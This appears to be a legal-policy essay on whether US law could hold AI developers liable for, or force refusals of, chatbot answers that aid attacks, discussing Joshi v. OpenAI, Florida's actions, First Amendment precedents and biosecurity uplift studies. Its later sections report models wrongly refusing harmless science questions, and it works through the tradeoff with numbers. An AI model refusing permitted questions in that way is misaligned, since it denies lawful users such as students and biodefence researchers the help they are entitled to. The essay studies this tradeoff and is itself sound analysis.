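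Liability is less predictable than a statute. A jury decides after an attack whether the company should have withheld an answer, and a jury in another state may decide differently. Tone thinks this may silence AI developers more than newspapers, because developers can't check every sentence in advance as an editor can. He says they would need broad restrictions, such as blocking whole subjects. He cites a tracker that counts nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers, though some concern other matters, such as bad medical advice.

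### Three kinds of claim

| Claim | What the victim must prove | Fault required |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and so caused the injury | Carelessness |
| Design defect | The product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or its design carried more risk than benefit | Often none |
| Civil aiding and abetting | The company knowingly gave substantial help to someone else's wrongful act | At least knowing participation |

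The main obstacle to the first two claims is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), which Judge Krause cited in her gun-file opinion. Two people relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to pick wild mushrooms, ate them and became so ill that they needed liver transplants. They sued the publisher. By Tone's account, the Ninth Circuit held that product liability covers a book as a physical object but not the ideas in it, and that a publisher has no duty to investigate whether its books are accurate.

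*Winter* differs in two ways from a case about a chatbot used before a shooting. The publisher was accused only of failing to check the book, while an AI company trains the system that composes the answer. Tone also defends the rule by arguing that readers can weigh ideas for themselves, but a shooting victim never saw the chatbot's answer. Bobby Joe Wilson likewise had no part in the sale of *Hit Man*, but Magistrate Judge Coffin still dismissed her negligence and product claims.

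The leading case on aiding and abetting is *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which relatives of a terrorism victim sued Twitter because terrorists had used its platform. The Supreme Court asked whether Twitter had consciously and culpably taken part in the attack to help it succeed. The Court rejected the claim, saying in a passage Tone quotes that it rested "less on affirmative misconduct and more on passive nonfeasance", or failure to act. Tone concludes that a developer sued for doing too little to prevent harm cannot be an aider and abettor.

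He is probably right about a developer that merely fails to monitor its users. But Twitter carried messages that other people had written, whereas a chatbot writes the answer itself. A victim could argue that supplying the answer is an act, not a failure to act. She would still have to show that the company took part consciously, which is difficult if no employee knew of the conversation.

### *Joshi v. OpenAI*

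On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded several others at Florida State University in Tallahassee. Phoenix Ikner, a student there, has pleaded not guilty to murder and attempted murder, and prosecutors intend to seek the death penalty, according to Martin (2026) in *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*. Vandana Joshi, whose husband, Tiru Chabba, was killed in the shooting, sued OpenAI and Ikner in federal court. Her lawyers, Bell, Francis, Sellers and colleagues, filed the *Complaint* (2026) on 10 May. In August a survivor filed a separate federal suit against OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies, according to Sutton (2026) in *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*.

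Joshi alleges that Ikner had hundreds of conversations with ChatGPT over several months. Many were about homework, exercise and dating, while others were about loneliness, depression, extremist politics and past school shootings. She alleges that ChatGPT identified guns in photographs he uploaded, explained how to use them, and told him when the student union was busiest and what kinds of shooting attract national news coverage. On the day of the attack, she says, he asked what would happen after a shooting at the university and what would happen to the person responsible.

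The complaint quotes no message in which Ikner announced a plan. Joshi argues that the conversations taken together would have revealed one to "any thinking human", and that ChatGPT neither made the connection nor alerted anyone. She also alleges that ChatGPT encouraged Ikner's delusions, but the answers she quotes at length are informational. By her account, it advised him to see a therapist and twice gave him details of a suicide hotline.

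She accuses OpenAI of negligence, gross negligence, defective and negligent design, and failure to warn. She also alleges negligent entrustment, which means supplying something to someone the supplier knows, or should know, is likely to use it dangerously. Her wrongful-death claim depends on these other claims. She does not accuse OpenAI of aiding and abetting, so she need not prove that it consciously took part in the attack, but her whole case then depends on theories that courts have been reluctant to apply to words.

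The design claim comes closest to a refusal mandate. Joshi lists safeguards that she says OpenAI could have used, including firm instructions not to give certain kinds of answers, output filters, software that infers a user's intent, memory that detects patterns of risk across conversations, and human review. If a jury accepted her argument, other developers would have a strong reason to treat these safeguards as compulsory. The instructions and filters would block answers, though human review alone would not. A state that required those two safeguards by statute would have to defend the requirement under the First Amendment.

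Joshi also expects OpenAI to rely on Section 230, the federal law that protects online services from liability for information that someone else provides. She argues that the law does not cover ChatGPT because OpenAI helps create the answers. That is a plausible reading of the statute, but the court has not ruled on it.

OpenAI denies wrongdoing. Its spokesman told Martin that ChatGPT gave factual answers available from many public sources and did not encourage illegal activity. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company asked the court in September to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. In October Joshi replied that OpenAI could not use the First Amendment to shield its conduct, Law360 reported. The court appears not to have ruled on the motion by early December. A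 ruling that lets the case continue would be provisional, like the one in *Garcia*.

### The dispute over a duty of care

A negligence claim fails if the company owed the victim no duty of care. Tone argues that courts should not recognise such a duty for general information that a chatbot provides, comparing the chatbot to a published work and to a stranger giving advice.

Courts have protected many kinds of published work from these claims. After a teenager's suicide, his mother sued the maker of *Dungeons & Dragons*, alleging that he could no longer separate the game from reality. The Sixth Circuit upheld the dismissal of her case, fearing that the only practical way to keep the game from every fragile person would be to stop selling it. More recently, a family tried to avoid these precedents by suing Netflix over the algorithm that recommended a series about suicide, rather than over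 the series itself. The court rejected this distinction, writing, "Without the content, there would be no claim."

Tone's example of the stranger is a 1959 Pennsylvania case in which a coal operator taunted a visitor into jumping into a water-filled trench, where the visitor drowned. The state's Supreme Court held that the operator was not liable for the taunts, because an adult of sound mind can reject what he hears. The precedent helps a company sued by a user who followed bad advice, but it helps little against Joshi, because her husband received no advice.

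Plaintiffs reply that a chatbot can coach a particular person through a harmful act, which no book does. In a suit against Google, a father alleges that the Gemini chatbot sent his son on a series of violent "missions" that referred to real companies and places and ended in the son's suicide. Tone concedes that courts treat informed collaboration differently from general advice. He gives the example of a stranger who hears of someone's plan to rob a particular bank, coaches the robber through it and suggests where to hide the money.

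The coaching argument is strong if the allegations against Google are true, because the chatbot itself would have proposed the violence. Joshi's version is weaker because Ikner allegedly asked the questions, and most of the quoted answers would have been the same for anyone who asked, though the advice about guns in his own photographs was more individual. She also has to describe ChatGPT in two ways that are hard to reconcile. Her complaint calls the publicly available copies "uniform and not customized by the manufacturer in any way" to bring ChatGPT within product law, but she also stresses that it remembered Ikner, flattered him and adapted to him, to distinguish it from a book. Her lawyers could answer that the software is uniform and only the conversations vary, but the harm she describes came from the conversations.

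Tone also objects that a developer whose model can discuss any subject has much less reason to foresee a particular attack than someone who publishes a guide to bombing a named building. Courts in some states consider how a new duty would affect the community before they recognise it, and Tone expects this duty to make chatbots withhold a great deal of useful information.

Joshi does have one helpful precedent in *Braun*, where the Eleventh Circuit upheld negligence damages over the "Gun for Hire" advertisement. Her case is in a Florida federal court, which must follow the Eleventh Circuit. But *Braun* required wording that would alert a publisher to the danger without investigation. Brown argues in *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting*, a Reason column, that Ikner's questions would not have met that standard. People ask how guns work because they hunt or are curious, and a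 frightened student might well ask what would happen after a shooting on campus.

Brown also doubts that the answers made any difference, since an ordinary search would have produced the same information. Paladin's lawyers planned a similar argument about *Hit Man*. The complaint gives Brown's argument some support, because the shotgun Ikner allegedly asked about just before the attack failed to fire and he used a handgun instead. The answer about the student union is harder to dismiss, because the attack began within the busy period ChatGPT allegedly gave him. A jury could believe he chose the time because of that answer, although he was a student there and might already have known when the union was busy.

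### Florida's investigation and lawsuit

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI on 21 April 2026 after prosecutors reviewed Ikner's chat logs. "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder," he said in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026). The office said that under Florida law anyone who "aids, abets, or counsels" a crime can be as guilty as the person who commits it, as long as someone commits or attempts the crime.

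That summary omits the helper's state of mind. A gun-shop assistant who explains how a shotgun works to a customer who later kills someone is a murderer only if the assistant meant to help with the killing or, on a looser view, knew about it. Uthmeier's comparison, like New Jersey's Assembly Bill 5090, puts a person in the chatbot's place without specifying what that person knew or wanted. Prosecutors seem to be looking for evidence of what OpenAI knew or wanted. Their subpoena demanded the company's policies and training materials on users who threaten harm and on reporting crimes to the police, along with lists of managers and of employees who work on ChatGPT.

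Uthmeier later widened the investigation to the killing of two doctoral students at the University of South Florida, because the suspect had allegedly used ChatGPT too. The investigation was still under way in September.

On 1 June Florida also brought a civil suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The state alleges that they marketed ChatGPT aggressively, including to children, while hiding serious risks and falsely assuring users that it was safe (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026). In September a federal judge sent the case back to state court (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 2026).

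Deception is a safer basis for a lawsuit than the content of ChatGPT's answers. Fraud has no First Amendment protection, and a company that must describe its safeguards honestly can still let its chatbot answer the chemistry student. In *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, Calvert (2026) expects the suit to serve as a "playbook" for other plaintiffs and to suggest targets for new legislation.

On 28 September the state made a much broader request, asking the court to stop OpenAI and Altman from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. Walker and Lotz (2026) reported in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* that Uthmeier argues OpenAI cannot properly regulate its own technology. If a model's answers are protected speech, OpenAI could oppose the first part of the request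 as a prior restraint, because the order would prevent a new model from answering anyone until a third party had supplied its guardrails.

### The proposal for criminal penalties

On 8 September Uthmeier called for a law that would let prosecutors seek criminal penalties against companies whose AI systems take part in crimes. CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies* reported that the law would cover companies that own, control or distribute a system, including those with "practical control" over its design, training, deployment or safety settings. A convicted company could face fines, payments to victims, court-ordered monitoring and perhaps suspension of its business in Florida. Legislators will not consider a bill before March 2027 unless someone calls a special session.

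The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026) reported that Uthmeier's office had not yet released the full text of the legislation or specified its most important part, the level of knowledge, intent or involvement prosecutors would have to prove. Uthmeier himself raised the question of knowledge when describing his office's interest in executives, asking, "How aware were they of the behaviors of the crimes that took place?", according to WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes*.

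The answer will largely determine whether courts uphold the law. *Rice* relied on Paladin's purpose, and the majority in *Arthur* relied on the speaker's knowledge of a recipient's plan. If the Florida law required neither purpose nor knowledge, a company would be criminally liable for a stranger's crime no matter how careful it had been. Read literally, "distribute" would also cover the publisher of an open-weight model, who cannot see what users ask after they download it.

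### What it means for a company to know

A company mostly learns things through its employees. The clearest case is a reviewer who reads a message announcing an attack and leaves the account open. The timing rule in *Arthur* makes that legally risky for the company.

In her complaint, Joshi alleges that ChatGPT never flagged or escalated the conversations for human review, but also that OpenAI had "actual or constructive knowledge" that Ikner was using it dangerously. Constructive knowledge means what the company should have known, so it is closer to negligence than to actual knowledge. If no employee saw the conversations, Joshi could establish actual knowledge only by attributing it to OpenAI's software.

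The law is unsettled on whether a company knows what its software detects. Suppose a classifier flags a conversation as likely planning for violence and nobody at the company reads it. A victim could argue that the company built the classifier to detect such conversations, and should not escape responsibility by giving a machine a job that staff would otherwise do. But a cautious filter flags many innocent people, as Anthropic's biology filter does, and if most flagged users are harmless, a flag gives the company only grounds for suspicion. A court should therefore ask how often such flags are right and what the company's own rules required after a flag.

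Joshi could cite OpenAI's own public statements against its claim that it could not have known the plan. When Florida announced its first inquiry in April, the company said it builds ChatGPT "to understand people's intent", CBS News reported. The two statements are compatible, because judging the purpose of one request is easier than inferring a plan from questions spread over months. Brown adds that nobody has shown that ChatGPT could remember the earlier conversations. Joshi alleges that it recalled Ikner's recent conversion to Christianity, which suggests some memory but does not show that it retained his questions about guns.

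Repeated warnings can also change what a company should have foreseen. Tone accepts that evidence of warnings about a model's help with wrongful acts could strengthen a negligence claim, though he denies that it would create a duty of care or prove that the company intended harm. Joshi relies on reports of rushed safety testing and on a version of ChatGPT that flattered users so much that OpenAI withdrew it. Those warnings concerned the product in general, but a letter from the police or a relative about Ikner himself would have come much closer to the knowledge that *Arthur* requires.

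The rule on wilful blindness applies only to someone who believes that something is very probably true and deliberately avoids confirming it. A company might meet that test if it told its staff not to open flagged conversations so that it would never learn of a plan, but probably not if it left conversations unread to protect its users' privacy. Internal policies of the kind that Florida has subpoenaed could show a company's reason for not reading them.

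A knowledge standard gives companies an incentive not to look. A negligence standard would reverse that incentive, but it would probably also lead companies to refuse more often. At a press conference in Tampa, Uthmeier said that Ikner's questions should at the very least have prompted an alert to the police, WLRN reported. A duty to report would not directly restrict any answer, but Brown predicts that companies would report anyone who asked about guns or mental health, swamping the police and casting suspicion on innocent people.

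### The four users under a liability rule

A company that cannot tell which question about explosives will precede an attack may decide that explaining why some compounds are unstable earns it too little to justify the legal risk. A chemistry student could then be refused that explanation, even though she would harm nobody and no victim would sue over it.

The novelist would be better off under a rule that looked at one question at a time. While researching a book about a shooting, she might ask about weapons, crowds, news coverage and what happens to the killer, much the same pattern that Joshi says should have alerted OpenAI. A human reviewer who saw that she was also drafting chapters could probably tell that the questions were for a book, but an automated filter might not, and a company worried about negligence would have little reason to give her the benefit of the doubt.

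If the anonymous user later bombs a building, an aiding-and-abetting claim should fail under *Taamneh*, because the company did not consciously take part in his crime. A negligence claim would depend on whether the court recognised a duty of care, and *Winter* and *Herceg* weigh against one. On Joshi's account, Ikner falls between this user and the one who has announced an attack. He gave many more signs of danger than a stranger asking a single question, but none of the messages she quotes states a plan.

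Victims have their best case when the user has announced an attack. If an employee read the announcement and let the conversation continue, the company could hardly argue that the harm was unforeseeable, and its continued help would look like the informed collaboration that Tone distinguishes from general advice. If only a filter detected the announcement, a negligence claim would still be fairly strong, but an aiding-and-abetting claim would depend on whether a court attributed the filter's result to the company. If neither an employee nor a filter detected it, the victim would have to argue that the company should have built a better filter, and a court would need evidence of how well such filters work and how many innocent users they block.

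## What a government would have to prove, and the evidence so far

A state would need more than evidence about filters to defend a refusal mandate. An AI company can act on suspicion alone. OpenAI says in *ChatGPT agent*, a safety report on a 2025 product, that it activated its biological safeguards without "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help someone cause harm. But a government facing strict scrutiny has to prove that the harm is real, that its law would reduce it, that the law restricts little else, and that no milder measure would work as well.

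### Proof of harm after *Brown*

In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court voted seven to two to strike down California's ban on selling or renting violent video games to minors. Writing for the majority, Justice Scalia set a high standard of proof, requiring the state to identify an actual problem and show that restricting speech was necessary to solve it.

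California offered psychological studies linking violent games to aggression. The majority found that most of the studies showed correlation, not causation, and that the effects were small and similar to those of cartoons. The state argued that legislators may make a reasonable prediction when studies conflict. Scalia replied that courts defer to such predictions under intermediate scrutiny, but that under strict scrutiny the government loses if the evidence is ambiguous.

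The ban also fitted its purpose badly. California said it wanted to help parents, but the U.S. Supreme Court called the law "greatly overinclusive" because some of the children it covered had parents who did not object to the games. The law was also underinclusive, meaning that it left similar dangers untouched. It ignored violent cartoons and let any parent give a child the same games. A law need not deal with every danger at once, but a large gap makes judges doubt that the government is really worried about the danger it names, or that the law would achieve much.

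Congress once made it a crime to post sexual material harmful to minors on commercial websites unless the site checked visitors' ages. In 2004, the Supreme Court kept the law on hold because the government had not shown that a milder measure, filtering software on families' own computers, would work less well. A company challenging a refusal mandate would likewise only need to propose a plausible alternative, and the government would then have to prove that the alternative was inferior.

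Calvert, Bunker and Bissell, in an article on social science in the courts, suggest that *Brown* may have set the standard of proof too high. They contrast it with the dissent by Justice Breyer, who accepted California's evidence and deferred to its legislators. The criticism is stronger for weapons than for video games, because no researcher can ethically let volunteers carry out an attack to see whether a chatbot helped. A state would therefore look for a precedent in which the Court accepted a prediction about security.

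### Why the ban on training terrorist groups survived

The U.S. Supreme Court accepted such a prediction in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). Federal law forbids "material support" for foreign terrorist groups, including training and expert advice. An American human rights organisation wanted to teach two such groups, the Kurdish PKK and the Tamil Tigers of Sri Lanka, how to use international law and petition the United Nations.

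The government asked the Court to apply the milder test used for laws against conduct, such as burning draft cards. The Court unanimously refused, because whether the plaintiffs broke the law depended on what they said. It still upheld the ban, six to three. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, the majority applied strict scrutiny and found a compelling interest in stopping terrorism.

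In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court required much less proof than it would a year later in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*. The government did not have to show that teaching a terrorist group to petition the United Nations had ever led to an attack. The majority deferred to Congress and the State Department, which had concluded that any help frees a group's resources for violence, makes the group look legitimate and strains relations with allies.

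The ban was narrower than a refusal mandate in several ways. Justia's *Material Support of Terrorist Organizations* explains that it covered speech to particular foreign groups, under their direction or in coordination with them. The government had named those groups in advance, and a speaker violated the ban only if they knew that a group was on the list or engaged in terrorism. Anyone could still praise the groups independently. The Court said it was not deciding whether Congress could restrict independent speech or support for domestic organisations.

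The imagined statute, by contrast, covers every user, and neither the state nor the company knows in advance which users are dangerous. The Court's deference also depended on the federal government's expertise in national security and foreign affairs, and a state legislature has less of that expertise. A federal law on biological weapons, backed by findings from the intelligence agencies, would be easier to defend than a state law on explosives.

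The material support law also distinguishes between kinds of information. *The Supreme Court, Material Support, and the Lasting Impact of Holder* quotes the law's definition of training as teaching "designed to impart a specific skill, as opposed to general knowledge". The chemistry student who asks about unstable compounds is seeking general knowledge, while working instructions would impart a specific skill. A refusal mandate limited to specific skills would affect far fewer lawful users, although the novelist might still not get the detail she wants.

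### Laws that might face a milder test

A state could try to avoid strict scrutiny by regulating access to answers instead of the answers themselves, relying on *Paxton*, the 2025 decision on age checks for sexual websites. The Congressional Research Service notes in *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* that the Court used a less demanding test than in the 2004 case, which may signal a wider shift. Justice Kagan, whose dissent Howe (2025) quotes in *Court allows Texas' law on age-verification for pornography sites*, thought strict scrutiny plainly applied because the Texas law burdened speech based on its content, and adults have a right to see that speech. FIRE objects in *Supreme Court case upholding age-verification for online adult content* that the majority created a class of "partially protected speech".

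*Paxton* would be most useful in defending a law that let users see detailed answers after a quick check. Even if the state could establish that the answers are unprotected for some users, it would still need a way to identify those users. This would be harder than checking age with a driving licence, because no document proves that a chemist has no violent plans. A company could check whether a user works at a recognised laboratory, but that would exclude students and novelists, and users would have to give up their anonymity to get an answer.

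The other 2025 decision, *TikTok v. Garland*, concerned a federal law that would ban TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it. In January the Supreme Court upheld the law without dissent. It assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied, and used intermediate scrutiny because the government's main reason was unrelated to what anyone said on TikTok. Congress feared that China could collect data on some 170 million American users. The Court gave substantial weight to that concern, but stressed that its ruling was narrow and depended on a foreign adversary's control of the platform.

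On that reasoning, a law requiring AI companies to protect their model weights from foreign theft could qualify for the milder test, because a stolen model is dangerous regardless of its output to American users. A refusal mandate could not easily qualify, because the state would impose it to keep people from getting the information in the answers.

### Laboratory work with and without AI

If strict scrutiny applies, the state must first show that chatbots give dangerous people abilities they would otherwise lack. The strongest test so far is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They gave 77 of them, chosen at random, access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and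 OpenAI. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked.

Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory between June and August 2025. They worked without human guidance on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus, using a harmless virus. The companies' safety classifiers were off, so the trial measured what the models could contribute without them.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%) finished the core sequence of three tasks. The confidence interval for the ratio of these success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible both with AI cutting success by three quarters and with AI more than doubling it.

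AI may have helped modestly with smaller steps. In the AI group, 68.8% grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also did so about six days sooner on average. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

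The trial was too small to reliably detect an effect at the success rates it produced. The researchers had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core sequence. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They also supplied the equipment and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

A court could not conclude from this trial that chatbots are harmless, but under *Brown* the government bears the risk of uncertainty, so an inconclusive trial helps the law's challenger. The state's best reply is that the trial is out of date, since participants mostly used models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 became available only two weeks before the trial ended.

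### Computer tasks and attack plans

The effect of AI looks much larger when the work is done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy was about 5% for people with the internet alone and just over 17% for people with AI. The researchers report this as 4.16 times more accurate, a figure that is a ratio of odds.

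Novices with AI outscored experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests with an expert comparison, but the experts had just 15 to 30 minutes per question. Only part of the study was randomised. Ten participants without science backgrounds alternated between the two conditions in a fixed order, while 47 with science and programming backgrounds were randomly assigned for the coding tasks. The models again dated from mid-2025, and they often did better alone than with a novice using them.

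*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review published in September, concludes from results like these that AI may help substantially more with digital analysis than with physical work. It also suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than complete novices, because they ask better questions and can judge the answers. A trial of novices could therefore miss the group a legislature should worry about most.

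A third kind of study looks at planning. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, asked 527 non-experts to write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some used internet search, some used an AI model that had not yet been released, and some wrote a plan with search alone and then revised it with the model. Experts graded the plans without knowing which had involved AI.

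Gupta, who works at Amazon, and colleagues decided in advance that an improvement would count as material only if it was statistically significant, amounted to at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appeared in both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this standard, and the biological plans improved least. Yet the experts rated the model's teaching as expert-level or better in 19% of the biological cases and 69% of the chemical ones.

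A state that shows a judge an alarming, expert-quality answer has not shown that the answer helped anyone more than a search engine would have. Equally important, the study's grades are predictions, because nobody carried out the plans. A plan that experts rate highly might fail in a laboratory, and a modest improvement might matter a great deal to one capable person.

A newer test comes closer to measuring what one more model adds. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small exercise that tested whether the company's new model gave novices more help than Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model, in planning how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Reflection acknowledges that the results are not statistically significant and cover only one pathogen. The company has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

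### Expert tests and the companies' own findings

The companies' tests of recent models provide stronger evidence of danger, though they rarely include a comparison group. Anthropic's *System Card* for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on a test of practical virology on which experts averaged 0.221. Zhang and colleagues found that novices using mid-2025 models averaged 0.277 on a version of the same test. These scores show how much the models have improved, but Hong and colleagues found that strong test results may overstate how much a model helps in the laboratory.

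Anthropic also asked specialists to develop catastrophic scenarios with a version of the model that had no refusal training. They rated its help from 0, no more useful than a textbook or simple search, to 4, the level of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median score was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. Reviewers also found guessed figures and errors of scale, which people who knew the subject were more likely to catch.

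From this evidence Anthropic judges, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 cannot replace the rare experts needed to develop a new kind of weapon. It treats the model as able to give people with basic technical training significant help with known weapons, but says it is hard to be fully confident that the model has this ability. A state would cite this assessment as an industry admission. The company would answer that it had chosen to be careful and had not found that the harm is likely.

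Anthropic's assessment of the previous model, Mythos 5, was more worrying in one respect. In June the company said that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Trials with undergraduates cannot test that judgement. But well-resourced groups have more alternatives to a public chatbot, such as hiring specialists or running an open-weight model, so a refusal mandate might not do much to stop them.

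Outsiders have limited means of checking these findings. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that Anthropic's judgement depends heavily on human-run tests, and recommends that the company expand them and commission independent risk assessments. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, examined how transparent and verifiable the company's reporting was, but did not test the models. A legislature that wanted evidence able to withstand cross-examination would probably have to pay for its own experimental trial.

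### Explosives need separate evidence

None of these trials tested conventional explosives. A state could not use the biology results instead, because the obstacles differ. Making a biological weapon takes skills that most people lack even with instructions, so help with mistakes might be valuable. Bombers had been using easily found instructions for decades before chatbots existed.

To prove uplift for explosives, the state would need to compare people who had a chatbot with people who had only those older sources. Researchers could have both groups write plans and have experts grade them anonymously, as in the Amazon study. Police files might also show whether attackers had failed with public manuals and then succeeded with a chatbot. A chat log containing questions about explosives would, by itself, be no stronger evidence of uplift than a manual found in a suspect's home.

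A judge might also tolerate more uncertainty about one danger than the other. *Brown* makes no exception for catastrophes, but judges who deferred to Congress about terrorism may defer again where one failure could kill tens of thousands of people. Deference is harder to justify for a single bomb.

### What a mandate would add

Even solid proof of uplift would not show that a refusal mandate works, because the trials compare people who have AI with people who don't, while the statute would change only how often AI refuses. Leading companies' models already refuse many of the requests the statute covers, so its benefit should be measured only by the additional dangerous requests it blocks.

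Zhang and colleagues offer some evidence that voluntary safeguards could be improved. Of the participants with AI, 89.6% gave no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards. But the researchers inferred this largely from written comments. The participants were also answering science questions, and a model does not necessarily make a mistake by answering a legitimate question about virology.

The Amazon study contains better evidence that safeguards can reduce a specific danger once a developer has measured it. After finding radiological uplift, the company retrained the model and updated its content filters, and in a repeat of the test the model no longer met the threshold. But a challenger could argue that Amazon did this without a refusal mandate, and a state would then have to point to companies that had not taken similar steps.

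### Wrongful refusals and missed requests

Narrow tailoring depends on how many lawful users the law would affect, and the published figures are hard to use. Anthropic reported in August that it had cut biology fallbacks by 85%, but this is a relative change, so the share of lawful questions still interrupted depends on the original rate. If the cut applied evenly, a filter that had interrupted 10% of lawful biology questions would now interrupt 1.5%, and one that had interrupted 1% would now interrupt 0.15%. Anthropic says the change mainly helps people asking everyday health and educational questions, such as how to interpret a laboratory result.

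GPT-6 Astra's improvement on its predecessor does not show how often it errs with ordinary users either. OpenAI says in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that it built the tests from conversations that earlier models had handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. The rates are useful for comparing models, but a court could not use them to estimate how many people would be turned away under a statute.

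The results for Mythos 5.1 show the tradeoff within one model. It rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects, but it gave undesirable answers to harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. The public version, Fable 5.1, adds a biology filter that compensates for some of those failures but also causes wrongful refusals.

An independent comparison found large differences between companies. In *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization*, Richter (2026) put 73 harmless science questions to four assistants. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark scored very high, ChatGPT 5.2 was partly useful, and Claude Opus 4.5 gave the least help and apparently refused some questions wrongly. Gemini seemed to miss the context in other questions that hinted at a harmful purpose. Richter worked alone with a small set of questions, and all the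 companies have since changed their models. Still, the results suggest that a uniform duty to refuse would affect some companies' users much more than others'.

Refusals can do more than inconvenience researchers. Anthropic commissioned an exercise in which five biologists, each working with an AI specialist, had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the work of plant disease specialists from that of general microbiologists, and seven of the nine participants who gave a rating thought the task impossible without Anthropic's model. These ratings were opinions from an exercise run for the model's maker, but the results suggest that blocking detailed biology answers would slow some of the people who defend against biological threats. Anthropic's scheme for vetted users protects established laboratories from these delays better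 than it protects students.

### A worked example

Because dangerous users are rare, even an accurate filter can refuse many lawful people for each dangerous request it stops. Nobody has published a reliable count of dangerous requests, so the following numbers are assumptions chosen for illustration:

- In one month, 10 million people each ask a chatbot one question on a guarded subject.
- One in 10,000 of them intends to use the answer in an attack, which makes 1,000 dangerous requests.
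- The filter stops 95% of dangerous requests.
- It wrongly refuses 1% of lawful ones.

The filter then stops 950 dangerous requests and refuses 99,990 lawful users, or about 105 for each dangerous request it stops. In general, if *p* is the dangerous share of requests, *s* the share of dangerous requests stopped and *f* the share of lawful requests refused, the ratio is *f*(1 − *p*) ÷ *sp*. The table varies the assumptions to show which matter most.

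| Assumptions | Dangerous requests stopped | Lawful users refused | Lawful users refused per dangerous request stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 950 | 99,990 | About 105 |
| One request in 1,000 is dangerous | 9,500 | 99,900 | About 11 |
| One request in a million is dangerous | 9 or 10 | About 100,000 | About 10,500 |
| Wrongful refusals fall by 85%, to 0.15% | 950 | About 15,000 | About 16 |
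| A stricter filter stops 99% but wrongly refuses 10% | 990 | 999,900 | About 1,010 |

The share of dangerous users greatly affects the result, and it is the number a state is least likely to know. Better filters help a great deal, so courts have reason to be wary of old figures.

Suppose the company already runs the original filter voluntarily, and a mandate with heavy penalties pushes it to adopt the stricter one. The law then stops 40 more dangerous requests and causes about 900,000 more wrongful refusals. That is roughly 22,500 wrongful refusals for each additional dangerous request stopped, far more than the averages in the table. A judge assessing the statute should use this figure, because the law did not cause the refusals that the voluntary filter was already producing.

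A filter can stop a request without preventing an attack. If nine in ten of the dangerous users the original filter stops find adequate instructions elsewhere, it keeps only 95 of them from getting instructions, and the number of wrongful refusals for each one rises from 105 to about 1,050. For explosives, the proportion who find another source may be even higher. For a biological weapon, a judge might accept thousands of wrongful refusals to stop one capable attacker, particularly if lawful users still got a partial answer or a reply from a weaker model.

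### Search engines, open weights and physical controls

A challenger would also use *Brown* to ask why the imagined statute singles out chatbots. Search engines lead to much of the same material, and many now place an AI-written summary above the links. Hong and colleagues had to block those summaries to keep their comparison group from using AI, and Zhang and colleagues told their comparison group how to avoid them. A law that covered chatbots but not the summaries would leave a nearly identical service unregulated.

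The state could extend the law to the summaries and defend the exemption for ordinary links by arguing that AI selects, explains and corrects information. That defence depends on the uplift evidence. It has some support for computer-based biology tasks, where AI's measured advantage over search is large, and less for laboratory work. No trial has yet supported it for explosives.

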